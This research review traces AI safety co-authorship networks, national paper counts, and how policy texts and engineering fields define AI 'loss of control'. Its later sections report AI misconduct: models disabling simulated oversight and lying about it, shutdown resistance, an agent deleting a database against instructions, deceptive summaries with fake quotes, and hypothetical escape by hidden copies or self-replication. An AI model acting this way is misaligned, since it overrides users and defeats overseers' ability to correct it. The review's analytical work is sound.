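The distraction argument is the complaint that work on extinction risk takes resources from people whom AI already harms. Roytburg and Miller call the result "deferred justice", because those people have to wait for fairness until someone has dealt with a danger that may never occur.

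One reply is that the two kinds of work don't always compete for the same resources. A donor who worries about extinction might otherwise have given nothing to work on biased hiring software. Some research also serves both causes. Roytburg and Miller point out that interpretability methods, which safety researchers use to examine how models work internally, could help ethics researchers audit them. These replies are stronger for research than for politics, because a summit agenda or a minister's diary has limited space and one subject can push out another.

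The scoping argument is the engineers' objection that calls for justice don't tell them what to change in a model. But much of ethics research is specific, including numerical fairness metrics and methods for reducing bias. Other proposals concern institutions, such as audits, regulation, or a say for the people affected, and a proposal for an audit isn't flawed because it doesn't change the model's architecture. Safety research has a version of the same problem. Roytburg and Miller mention critics who use "safetywashing" to mean treating benchmark scores as proxies for moral criteria.

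The scoping argument seems to be a fair complaint about particular papers but a weak one about the whole field. If it does influence people, it probably leads them to favour concepts that come with a test or a number, such as dangerous-capability evaluations.

The network data don't show whether either argument caused the separation. Different conferences, funders and university departments would produce the same pattern even if nobody had heard of the arguments. Roytburg and Miller cite these institutional barriers and recommend shared benchmarks, joint conferences with mixed review panels, and research that combines the two fields' methods.

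Roytburg and Miller's 2025 abstract also claimed that policy frameworks and safety benchmarks increasingly mirror the split. The study contains no policy documents that could show this, and the abstract of the version they published in July 2026 omits the claim.

### A smaller network of safety papers

Doctoral students in social science built a smaller network from 200 AI safety papers published between 2015 and 2025. They chose the papers by hand, starting from landmark works and expert reading lists, because they worried that keyword searches would distort the result. The papers have 1,815 authors at 363 institutions, and more than 95% of the authors belong to a single connected group.

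People who have worked at more than one institution connect much of the co-authorship network. They make up less than a tenth of all authors but more than 60% of the quarter who most often lie on the paths between others. Many moved between universities and companies in mid-career. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind each produced more papers than any university, but universities were more central in the network because the companies' researchers wrote mostly with their own colleagues.

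This smaller network looks far more connected than Roytburg and Miller's, but the two are hard to compare. It counts connections of any length and includes authors with only one paper. Its papers average at least nine authors each, and long author lists create ties very quickly, so a paper with 50 authors produces 1,225. The selection also favours papers that insiders consider canonical. Readers of the draft objected that it left out hundreds of papers from fellowship programmes, which borrow mentors from universities and companies and might account for some of the universities' apparent importance.

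The career moves are perhaps the most interesting result on how concepts spread, because a researcher who moves from a university to a company can take a definition along without writing a joint paper.

### Counting papers by country

National figures depend heavily on what counts as AI safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown's CSET, uses a broad definition. Its analysis, *The state of global AI safety research*, counts about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022, roughly 2% of all AI research. Authors in the United States contributed to 40% of them, authors in Europe to 19% and authors in China to 12%. Among the most-cited tenth of articles, the shares were 58% for the United States, 20% for China and 15% for Europe.

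ETO's count leaves out articles published only in Chinese, so it probably understates China's share. It also includes work on algorithmic fairness and gender bias, which Roytburg and Miller would assign to ethics. The figures therefore can't show which country leads in research on catastrophic risk.

An older CSET brief, *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Ashwin Acharya, 2022), has a similar limitation for a different reason. It grouped papers by their citations to one another. Toner and Acharya started with 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers matched their keywords, then screened them by hand and kept eight, containing 15,197 papers. Chinese output on robustness, the study of why generally reliable systems fail, grew rapidly between 2018 and 2020. Chinese researchers lagged much further behind on interpretability, where the European Union came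 a close second to the United States. Toner and Acharya suggest that Europe's 2016 privacy law may have encouraged this work by raising the prospect of a legal right to explanations. If so, the law influenced research, whereas the usual account has experts influencing governments.

The largest of the eight clusters, with 4,406 papers, dealt almost entirely with inputs designed to make a system fail, such as a photo altered so that software mistakes a dog for an ostrich. Toner and Acharya also found a cluster on AI risks and the future of AI, but put it in an appendix. A country could therefore do very well in their main results without publishing anything about loss of control or weapons.

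*The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), by the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, uses a much narrower count. It covers papers and preprints that had substantial Chinese contributions and dealt with frontier models, meaning the largest general-purpose models and AI systems for scientific research. It reports nearly 15 such papers a month over the previous six months, up from about 6 a month over the seven months before that. It also identifies 11 key research groups, each with a senior author on at least three of these papers.

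Concordia AI announced the latest edition in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, on 14 July 2026. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), that edition counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025. It listed 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities, and found that the Shanghai AI Laboratory had co-authored about one paper in ten.

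The increase is large, but its exact size is uncertain. Cognitive Revolution's 2026 podcast episode *Nathan Goes to China* describes growth from a couple of papers a month in 2023 to between 50 and 60, which is more than tenfold. From the 2024 edition's figure of 6 a month, the rise is a little under tenfold. A single month's count is also a poor guide, because researchers often release papers around conference deadlines.

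Concordia's staff sorted the Chinese papers into alignment, robustness, monitoring and systemic safety, categories they adapted from the American researcher Dan Hendrycks. They also excluded most work on AI security, although the usual Chinese term, 人工智能安全, covers both safety and security. The count therefore shows that Chinese researchers are publishing much more work that fits an imported definition of the field. A count based on the Chinese term would give a different total and perhaps a different trend.

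Individual papers show more about concepts than the totals do. *The State of AI Safety in China* reports that by early 2024 the Shanghai AI Laboratory had a benchmark with questions on biological and chemical harms, and researchers at Tianjin University were testing models for "power-seeking". Chinese researchers were therefore using the vocabulary of catastrophic risk several months before TC260 published its first framework. Some of the framework's concepts could have come from this domestic work, alongside any borrowed directly from abroad.

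Cognitive Revolution also lists Chinese papers that closely resemble Western ones, on subjects such as self-replication, deception and models that behave differently during tests. Most of these resemblances are weak evidence of influence, since researchers who study similar models will run into similar problems. The 2025 Chinese paper *R²AI* is better evidence because it cites the Western "Guaranteed Safe AI" agenda in its opening paragraph. The host also reports that a Chinese technology company runs an AI agent that reads American discussions of AI safety and files a daily report on them, a kind of exposure that co-authorship networks would not detect.

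### Counting policies and test results

Counts of company documents suggest that a concept's format can spread faster than its practice. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that the number of companies with frontier safety frameworks had more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12. A framework with vague intentions adds as much to this total as one with firm commitments.

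Chinese AI developers publish few safety test results, despite the growth in research. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models released by nine leading Chinese developers between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that the analysts could match to the model, and nine had one at or before launch. The companies may have run other tests privately.

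The 3.6% figure counts models rather than companies. According to the notes to the Cognitive Revolution episode, five out of ten Chinese companies publish safety evaluations. Both figures can be true if a company publishes results for one model and releases dozens more without any. The 3.6% is also a poor measure of current practice because the 857 models go back to 2021, before dangerous-capability evaluations were common anywhere.

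Larger collections sort AI documents or risks by subject. They include AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, and MIT's AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks drawn from published classifications. These collections can help researchers find documents about weapons or about systems beyond human control. But a single label such as "loss of control" would cover documents that use the term to mean very different things.

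No dataset yet shows whether a concept keeps its meaning when it moves from one community or country to another. To build one, researchers would have to code the features of successive definitions in their original languages. For now, the only way to find out is to compare the documents.

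## Loss of control: where the idea came from and how documents define it

People worried about losing control of machines long before "loss of control" became a standard phrase. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, reviewed 130 works on AI risk and found that most did not use the phrase. They suspect it is a relatively new name for this threat. A keyword search would therefore miss most of the idea's history.

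### From Wiener to Russell

Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that destroyed its machines because it feared they would come to rule. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, points out that Alan Turing cited the novel the only time he wrote about machines taking control, although Butler's machines never take control.

Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things), turned the worry into a technical one. In a 1960 article in *Science*, he argued that machines may act too fast for their operators to correct them. A machine could therefore do damage without resisting anyone, so operators should make sure the purpose they give it is the one they really want. Wiener compared such machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes exactly as worded.

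I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added the idea of runaway capability. In a 1965 essay, Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good wrote that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", but he said little about how to meet that condition.

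In a 2012 paper and the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom explained why a machine might not be docile. He argued that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, so a very capable machine won't necessarily share people's goals. He also argued that machines with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones, such as staying in operation, keeping their goals unchanged and acquiring resources. Such a machine would have a reason to stop people from correcting it. Permanence is also central to Bostrom's account, though it hardly matters in Wiener's article. If the machine gained a large enough lead over everyone else, nobody could ever reverse the outcome.

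Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, emphasised design more. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he attributes the problem to the usual way of building AI, which is to give a machine a fixed objective to optimise. He would rather build machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from human behaviour. Such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off, since their attempt to do so is evidence that it is doing something wrong. Russell also set a lower threshold for capability. Stix and colleagues note that a later essay of his refers only to a "sufficiently capable machine", which need not surpass human intelligence.

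### The argument and its objections

None of these writers sets out the argument in quite this form, but together they supply four premises:

1. People build a system capable enough to defeat their attempts to control it.
2. The system pursues an objective that they did not intend.
3. It resists correction, because correction would interfere with that objective.
4. People never regain control, and the result is catastrophic.

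The argument needs all four, so someone can accept that AI systems already have unintended objectives and still reject the conclusion.

For a long time, critics could say that AI systems weren't capable enough to cause a loss of control. Bengio and colleagues still said so of current systems in February 2026, using evidence published before December 2025. That evidence is quickly becoming outdated. They also reported that the length of task an AI agent could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By July 2026, the Singapore AI Safety Institute was describing control-undermining behaviour as a major practical challenge for safety testing.

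A more durable objection is that the capability required for loss of control isn't fixed. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* points out that it rises as safeguards improve, and that some AI progress could help people supervise other AI systems. The usual reply is that safeguards take time and money, so companies or governments in a race may skip some of them. Better measurements of AI capability therefore can't settle the premise alone, because it depends partly on how people behave.

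Training on human feedback has substantially reduced some unwanted behaviour, such as offensive outputs, which is a fair objection to the picture of AI as a genie that takes every wish literally. But feedback can also reinforce the wrong behaviour. In one experiment that the 2025 report describes, people with little time rated summaries written by an AI system. The system learned to write summaries that were more convincing but less accurate, some with fake quotations that the raters believed. The experiment supports the premise that an AI system can learn a wrong objective, though such a system is still far from having a stable plan of its own.

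Russell illustrates the premise of resistance to correction with a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee: "You can't fetch the coffee when you're dead". Some researchers have built mathematical models in which most goals give a capable system a reason to evade control. According to the 2025 report, some key models assume that every way of generalising from training is equally likely, which is false. Many of these mathematical models also rely on an AI system's "goals", which nobody can yet observe directly in general-purpose AI.

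Experiments provide evidence that doesn't depend on this mathematics. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) assessed 19 studies of eight properties, including self-preservation, strategic deception and autonomous replication. Three coauthors independently rated whether each study measured the property it claimed to, covered the property's full scope, and produced results likely to hold outside the laboratory. They rated both loss of control overall and self-preservation "weakly plausible". No study scored well on the last of these criteria.

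The grade describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the event, and covers only systems available up to mid-2025. Uuk and colleagues add that realistic tests of the most dangerous behaviours might be irresponsible to run, so the evidence could remain weak even if the danger were real. That seems right, but it also makes the premise hard to refute.

The reviewers disagree about situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. Uuk and colleagues rated it "weakly implausible" because the study with the strongest methods found evidence against it. Two other studies found evidence for it, but they couldn't rule out that the models had merely memorised facts about themselves. Bengio and colleagues wrote that leading models were starting to show it reliably. They had newer evidence and relied more on models recognising tests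 than on models answering questions about themselves.

**Lasting loss.** The 2025 report notes that computer viruses have long spread in huge numbers, almost irreversibly, without bringing down the internet, so people can permanently lose control of software and carry on. Gruetzemacher's account of hostile AI suggests that a capable AI system, unlike a virus, might adapt its plans when people fight back, for example by hiding dormant copies of itself or persuading people to relax their containment measures. This shows how a loss of control could last, but not that it would be catastrophic. The 2025 report concedes that researchers have described the routes to catastrophe only in general terms.

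### Seven definitions

Current definitions draw on this argument very unevenly. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* defines loss of control as general-purpose AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". The corresponding chapter of the 2026 edition instead describes regaining control as "either extremely costly or impossible".

Stix and colleagues collect several other definitions. The 2025 Singapore Consensus refers to "advanced AI systems such as AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks) and repeats the phrase about no clear path back. Scientists and company representatives who met in Shanghai that year for the International Dialogues on AI Safety defined loss of control by the "catastrophic and existential risks" it poses.

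Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, quote the EU Code of Practice's definition of loss of control in full. The definition covers the danger that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The Code then lists possible sources of the risk, including misalignment, deception, self-replication and power-seeking.

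The two American texts treat loss of control as a type of incident. California's SB 53 has a list of "critical safety incidents", which a California State Assembly committee document reproduces. One of them is "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a much longer definition in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025). Under their bill, a loss-of-control scenario is one in which an AI system does any of the following:

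- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming
- deviates from rules that its designers or operators have set
- alters its operating rules or safety constraints without authorisation
- operates beyond its intended scope
- pursues goals different from those its designers or operators intended
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms
- otherwise behaves unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity"

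The table codes these definitions against the classic argument. It covers the definitions themselves, not everything else in the documents.

| Definition | Capability required | Wrong goal required? | Control or oversight | Severity | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic argument | Enough to defeat human control | Yes | Control | Catastrophic | Permanent |
| International AI Safety Report 2025 | General-purpose; no level stated | No | Control | Not stated | No clear path back |
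| International AI Safety Report 2026, chapter | General-purpose; no level stated | No | Control | Not stated | Extremely costly or impossible |
| EU Code of Practice | No level stated | No; a possible source | Control: direct, modify or shut down | Not stated | Not required |
| Singapore Consensus 2025 | Advanced, "such as AGI" | No | Control | Not stated | No clear path back |
| Shanghai statement 2025 | General-purpose; no level stated | No | Control | Poses catastrophic and existential risks | Not stated |
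| SB 53 incident clause | Frontier model | No | Control | Death or bodily injury | Not required |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | None | No; one option of seven | Either | Unclear; see below | Not required |

None of the seven definitions requires the AI system to have a wrong goal, although wrong goals were central to the argument from Wiener to Russell. Omitting this requirement makes sense because the 2025 report includes cases in which a person deliberately tells an AI system to resist interference. Such a system would be doing what that person intended.

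Most of the definitions refer to control, but some that Stix and colleagues found refer to oversight instead. A team can have one without the other. It might read every log of an agent it cannot stop, or have a working off switch for an agent that nobody is watching. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) is closer to the control definitions, since its test is whether a human operator can still prevent or constrain unwanted outcomes.

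The breadth of the Hawley–Blumenthal definition depends on whether "harmful to humanity" applies to all seven items or only the last. If it applies only to the last, an agent that ignores one harmless instruction meets the definition. The position of the phrase favours this much broader reading, though a court or agency might well resist the result.

The wording also shows that the Shanghai statement and the 2025 Singapore Consensus borrowed from the 2025 report. The Shanghai statement shares thirteen consecutive words with the report, which came out first, and the Singapore Consensus shares its phrase about a clear path. Yoshua Bengio chaired the report and led the writing of the Singapore Consensus. Without an acknowledgement, copied wording and a shared author are about the strongest evidence of borrowing there is. The Shanghai statement keeps the report's description of systems outside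 anyone's control but replaces the condition about recovery with one about severity.

### What changed between the 2025 and 2026 reports

The 2026 definition is wider than the 2025 one in one respect and narrower in another. The 2025 phrase "no clear path" describes what people know, while the 2026 phrase "extremely costly" describes what they would lose by regaining control. Suppose a rogue system depends on a region's data centres, and everyone agrees that switching off the region's power would stop it. The path to regaining control is clear but ruinous, so the 2026 wording covers this case and the 2025 wording arguably doesn't. If instead nobody can see how to stop a system but an engineer then finds an easy fix, only the 2025 wording would have applied.

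Stix and colleagues had already pointed out that the 2025 wording left unclear whether a case counts as loss of control when recovery is extremely difficult and costly but still possible. Charlotte Stix was also in the writing group for the 2026 edition, whose chapter discusses how a system's deployment, access and permissions affect the risk, much as Stix and colleagues do. They are therefore a likely source of the new wording, although this evidence is weaker than an explicit acknowledgement.

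The change was incomplete, because the executive summary and glossary of the 2026 edition still use the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". Two organisations could therefore quote the same report and adopt different definitions. Gruetzemacher based a plan on the chapter's wording. Under this plan, governments need ways to contain a system if regaining control would be extremely costly, but if it would be impossible, they can only prepare in advance, for instance by securing infrastructure to keep the system from reaching that point.

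Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, make a more basic complaint: writers on the subject often don't say what control is. This is largely fair, but there are exceptions. The 2025 report defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it if it behaves in unwanted ways. Uuk and colleagues use a scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which distinguishes four kinds of control:

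- explicit: the system follows orders literally
- implicit: it interprets orders with common sense
- intention-based: it works out what people want
- delegated: it acts on its own view of what people would approve of

According to Uuk and colleagues, developers lose control when they can no longer reliably predict or steer a system that is supposed to follow common sense or human intentions.

Chin and colleagues instead define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control even if no AI system gains it, because a disruption that stops them from achieving their goals is enough. The drawback is that the definition is broad, and Chin and colleagues accept that it implies the potential for loss of control has existed for a long time.

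### Three hard cases

"Loss of control" might describe each of these three cases, but very few people would apply it to all of them. In the first, a coding agent deletes a company's database after its user has told it not to change anything. In the second, a model in a laboratory test interferes with an attempt to shut it down. In the third, a society hands over one decision after another to AI systems until people can no longer take the decisions back, although none of the systems rebels. The answers below about whether each case counts apply the definitions literally.

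| Definition | Deleted database | Shutdown resistance in a test | Slow handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report 2025 | No | No | Yes, if there is no clear path back |
| International AI Safety Report 2026, chapter | No | No | Yes, if recovery is extremely costly or impossible |
| EU Code of Practice | Arguable | Evidence of the risk | Probably not |
| Singapore Consensus 2025 | No | No | Yes, if there is no clear path back |
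| Shanghai statement 2025 | No | No | Yes, if the risks are catastrophic |
| SB 53 incident clause | Only if someone is hurt | No | Probably not |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes | Yes | No, if each system follows its instructions and rules |

Stix and colleagues discuss a real incident in which an AI agent deleted a database. Read literally, the Code's definition of loss of control covers this incident, because the user couldn't "reliably direct" the agent. Stix and colleagues think the drafters didn't intend this, and they give two reasons. First, the concrete scenarios in the AI literature are all much larger. Second, the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. The second reason is stronger because it relies on the Code's own text, whereas the drafters didn't have to follow the literature. A developer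 assessing the larger risk should probably still consider the database incident.

Shutdown resistance in a test is evidence about what a system might do, but it isn't a loss of control if the testers can still end the experiment. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done, but the researchers remained in charge. The Singapore AI Safety Institute describes control-undermining behaviour as an early warning of loss of control, separate from the event itself.

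The Hawley–Blumenthal definition makes no such distinction and has no exception for tests. A careful developer who runs a hundred shutdown tests could therefore record more loss-of-control scenarios than a careless one who runs none. SB 53 avoids this problem because its separate clause on models that deceive their developers to get around controls excludes deception in evaluations designed to elicit it.

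A slow handover of control to AI systems is usually called gradual disempowerment, after 2025 work by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people to work, take part and pay taxes. If AI systems take over those roles, the institutions have much less reason to respond to human preferences. Each step may look sensible, and anyone who refuses to take it may lose out to competitors. Chin and colleagues quote a description of the end state, in which humans are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

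The Code fits this case poorly because it defines control as control over a model. A government might be able to switch off every model it uses but be unable to pay pensions the next morning if it did. Such a government has lost control of some of its own operations even though it still controls the models.

The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* classifies this kind of case as "passive" loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight, and distinguishes it from "active" loss of control, in which AI systems themselves undermine human control. A House of Lords Library briefing uses the same distinction, so it has reached at least one parliament. But the 2026 report moves passive loss of control to a footnote in its chapter on loss of control and discusses similar scenarios partly under human autonomy. Uuk and colleagues exclude passive loss of control from their assessment,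 and Stix and colleagues leave out disempowerment because the costs of its outcomes are too uncertain to estimate.

Researchers are therefore studying a narrower concept than their definitions allow. This is understandable, since it is easier to test in a laboratory whether a model lies than whether a civilisation is becoming dependent on AI. Gruetzemacher does include gradual disempowerment, as an "accidental" loss of control. In one of his examples, people have relied on AI for so long that they lose survival skills or can't collectively decide to switch it off.

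The philosopher Sven Nyholm, whose work Chin and colleagues summarise, objects that control isn't always good and that having less of it isn't always bad. People already delegate decisions to doctors and pilots. If people chose to hand over control and could regain it with reasonable effort, that would not be a loss of control as the 2026 report defines it. Without the condition about recovery, a definition can't easily separate delegation from disempowerment.

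The 2026 report and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill give opposite answers in all three cases.

### Degrees of loss of control

Stix and colleagues try to bring order to this by grading. They place scenarios on two axes: severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. This gives three categories:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is easy to contain.
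- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

They derived these categories from the literature. Of the 130 works, they extracted 40 scenarios that met at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic cost, which they used as a proxy for both axes. Costs ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion, and they converted them to a scale from 0 to 100:

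score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

On this scale, a tenfold increase in cost adds about 7 points. The least costly scenario scores about 71, and extinction scores 100. Stix and colleagues separated deviation from bounded loss of control using a threshold from a 2011 US national risk assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Adjusted for inflation, this is about $1.4 billion, or 62 points. Eight scenarios fell into the bounded category and four, all of them extinction scenarios, into the strict one. None counted as deviation.

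Stix and colleagues conclude that deviation isn't loss of control at all. That is sensible, and it keeps the deleted database out of discussions of catastrophe. But the absence of small scenarios supports their conclusion less than it seems to, because they chose works that consider the implications of future AI progress, and few people write detailed scenarios about minor future problems.

A bigger problem is that Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so every scenario has the same score on both axes. The graph therefore can't represent an AI program that nobody can ever remove but that does little damage, like some computer viruses, or a devastating failure that ends within an hour. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that cost is an imperfect proxy and that severity and persistence needn't always match.

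The bounded category is also wide. Its upper limit is nearly 400,000 times its lower limit, so it includes both a costly cyberattack and an event just short of extinction. Stix and colleagues expect later researchers to divide it further.

The grades rank events by the harm they cause, not by how much control people have lost. Shutdown resistance in a test causes almost no harm, so it would rank below a mistaken online purchase, even though it is much better evidence of whether people could keep control of a stronger system. The slow handover has no grade because Stix and colleagues excluded it. The grades are useful to an emergency planner who needs to know how bad an event could get, but treating them as a measure of control stretches the concept.

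The categories have already changed as they spread. Uuk and colleagues describe bounded loss of control as having high severity and low persistence, whereas the original describes such events as difficult to contain, potentially at great cost. A reader who knew only the later description might expect a bounded event to end quickly.

### What the law added and dropped

Wiener and Bostrom used the idea of loss of control to warn people about machines that didn't exist yet. Legislators have since used it to describe a kind of incident that governments should track. SB 53 requires a developer to tell the state when a loss of control injures someone. According to a California State Senate press release, the developer must report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have the US Department of Energy collect data on "adverse AI incidents",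 including loss-of-control scenarios. The senators introduced it on 29 September 2025, and the Senate referred it to committee.

Incident reporting could help with one of the gaps Uuk and colleagues found, the lack of evidence from real use. But they warn that in the worst cases nobody may be able to detect the incident or recover from it.

Neither SB 53's incident clause nor the Hawley–Blumenthal definition specifies whether people can regain control. Reporting requirements help to explain why permanence disappeared from definitions of loss of control. A duty to report within 15 days only makes sense if there is still a company to send the report and an office to read it, so legislators who want to learn from failures have to define them as events that people can survive.

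The argument about goals was also hard to turn into law, because an agency can establish that a person was injured but would struggle to prove what goal a model had. The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) accordingly mention loss of control among risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions", but do not explain why a machine would resist correction. The Code of Practice, which supports a law, keeps more of the argument by listing misalignment and power-seeking as possible sources of the risk.

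FedScoop reported that the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's adverse incidents include loss-of-control scenarios and "scheming behavior" as separate items, whereas in Bostrom's account, scheming is one way people lose control.

These choices change which events count as a loss of control. If a frontier model running factory equipment malfunctions and injures a worker before its operators can stop it, the developer may have to report a loss of control under SB 53, even if the model had no goal of its own and the operators cut the power a minute later. If a model copies itself to servers that nobody can trace but hurts no one, the event doesn't meet that clause, although it is much closer to what Bostrom feared.

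## Loss of control in engineering, intelligence and emergency planning

Several industries used "loss of control" as a technical term before it became common in writing about AI. Stix and colleagues searched these industries' regulations and guidance for a meaning that would also suit AI, and didn't find one.

### Older meanings

| Industry | What "loss of control" can mean |
|---|---|
| Aviation and space | An aircraft leaves its intended flight path; a remote pilot cannot command a drone; a collision with debris leaves a space station uncontrollable |
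| Nuclear power | A chain reaction leads to an explosion, as at Chernobyl; licensed radioactive material goes missing |
| Cybersecurity | Someone gains unauthorised access to personal information |
| Defence | An enemy takes control of a nuclear or autonomous weapon; information goes missing; someone interferes with command and control |
| Cars | The vehicle rotates away from the driver's intended path |

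Most of these are failures of either steering or custody. A skidding car is a failure of steering because it no longer responds to the driver, who is still at the wheel. Missing nuclear fuel is a failure of custody because nobody knows who has it. AI could fail in both ways, since an agent could ignore a stop command and a model could copy itself to an outside server.

Stix and colleagues argue that the older meanings don't transfer because they vary too much, often within a single industry, and because none of the industries has had to account for a system that itself drives the loss of control. A stalled aircraft, for example, does not act to prolong the stall. Some defence meanings involve an opponent, but the opponent is a person rather than the weapon itself. The older meanings also don't require the loss to be permanent, since pilots recover from stalls and lost fuel is sometimes found.

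The professions' methods have transferred more easily than their definitions. Four recent works apply safety engineering, cybernetics, intelligence warning and emergency management to AI. Most of their writers work on AI risk or AI governance, so they mainly show what AI researchers hope to get from these professions. A nuclear inspectorate rewriting its own rules to account for loss of control would be better evidence that a profession had adopted the concept.

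### Safety engineering

Barrett and colleagues use a method associated with the engineer Nancy Leveson. In her accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), accidents happen when inadequate controls let a system leave its safe limits, so almost every accident is a loss of control. Traditional hazard analysis focuses instead on finding the part that broke.

The basic unit is a control loop. A controller, here a human team, sends commands through an actuator to a controlled process, here a system that contains AI. Sensors send information back to the team. The team needs rules for choosing commands and an accurate understanding of how the process behaves.

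The accompanying analysis, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), has four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control loops.
3. Look for unsafe control actions. A command may be missing when the system needs it, cause a hazard when someone gives it, come at the wrong time, or last for the wrong length of time.
4. Work out why each unsafe action might happen.

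Barrett and colleagues expect errors of timing and duration to be especially hard to prevent, because AI can act much faster than the people supervising it.

The classic argument about machines with the wrong goals still appears in a few entries of a long table of causes. In one, the control action is a kill switch, which the AI system obeys only when doing so doesn't interfere with its own goals. But the table also includes an AI system that understands its operators' objectives better than they do and ignores a command that would create a hazard. An engineer therefore can't infer from disobedience alone that a system has the wrong goals.

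Other causes lie outside the model. Regulators may not have set any safety rules, or may have relaxed them after a few years in which luck, more than safety, prevented accidents. Staff may know that they should switch a system off but refuse because too much depends on it. An argument about the machine's motives would not address this problem, because the off switch works. The method's main contribution seems to be identifying such causes. It also widens what counts as evidence, because an inspector can find a lapsed audit or an outdated procedure without testing the model.

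The designers and operators of such systems are expected to act, as are regulators to some extent. Barrett and colleagues don't try to solve alignment or to say whether anyone should train or deploy more capable systems. They also exclude interacting AI agents and AI that modifies its own training, and they leave open whether the method would work for AI at or above human level. They note that a chief executive can control an organisation of thousands that is collectively far more capable than any one person. The comparison is only mildly reassuring, because employees think at about the same speed as their boss, and Barrett and colleagues accept that this may not be true of AI.

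They tried the method on an imaginary intelligence agency whose AI agents search chat messages for bomb threats, and found it straightforward to apply. This is some evidence that the method is convenient, but they didn't test whether it finds more hazards than other methods.

### Cybernetics

Chin and colleagues go back to Wiener's field. For them, being in control means setting and achieving goals, provided that success isn't a foregone conclusion. Nobody controls the sunrise, however reliably it happens. Control then has four aspects:

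- **Goal setting:** choosing goals, and replacing them when they fail.
- **A control loop:** sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and acting.
- **Requisite variety:** having enough different responses to cope with whatever the environment does. The idea comes from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. A heater that is too weak for a blizzard lacks variety, and so does a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year.
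- **Goal alignment:** making sure that the parts of an organisation work towards the goals of the whole.

Here, a person or group loses control of their own affairs, and the evidence is whether they still get what they set out to get. One of Chin and colleagues' examples is Klarna, a payments company that replaced much of its customer-service workforce with an AI assistant. The assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month and answered routine questions quickly. Klarna had lost variety, however, even though the assistant never resisted anyone. Service then deteriorated, especially in unusual cases, and the company promised to hire people again.

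Individuals can lose variety too. In one task from trials that Chin and colleagues cite, people practised fraction problems with an AI assistant, then lost access to it without warning. They solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant.

Anyone with goals to protect, from individuals to humanity as a whole, is responsible for acting. Chin and colleagues advise organisations to give AI systems more responsibility in small, reversible steps, and to reduce it once a system does worse than whatever it replaced.

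This approach keeps Wiener's interest in feedback and purpose but no longer requires the machine to be highly capable, resist correction or cause a catastrophe. "Alignment" now covers the relationship between a delivery company and its drivers as well as the one between people and AI. Chin and colleagues even count a missed train or a lost election as a loss of control. They insist on asking who has lost control, and at what level, because the voters who removed the government in that election were themselves exercising control.

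This definition is too broad to identify catastrophes, so Chin and colleagues separately ask whether people can recover from a loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* includes that condition in its definition, while Chin and colleagues leave it out of theirs. They also acknowledge that much of the existing debate concerns AI that could defeat human control no matter how well people had strengthened their institutions.

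### Intelligence warning

During the Cold War, American analysts drew up lists of signs that might precede an attack, such as troop movements or a build-up of equipment. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapt this practice for the Institute for Security and Technology. An *indicator* is something to watch for, and an *indication* is evidence that it has happened. They propose seven indicators:

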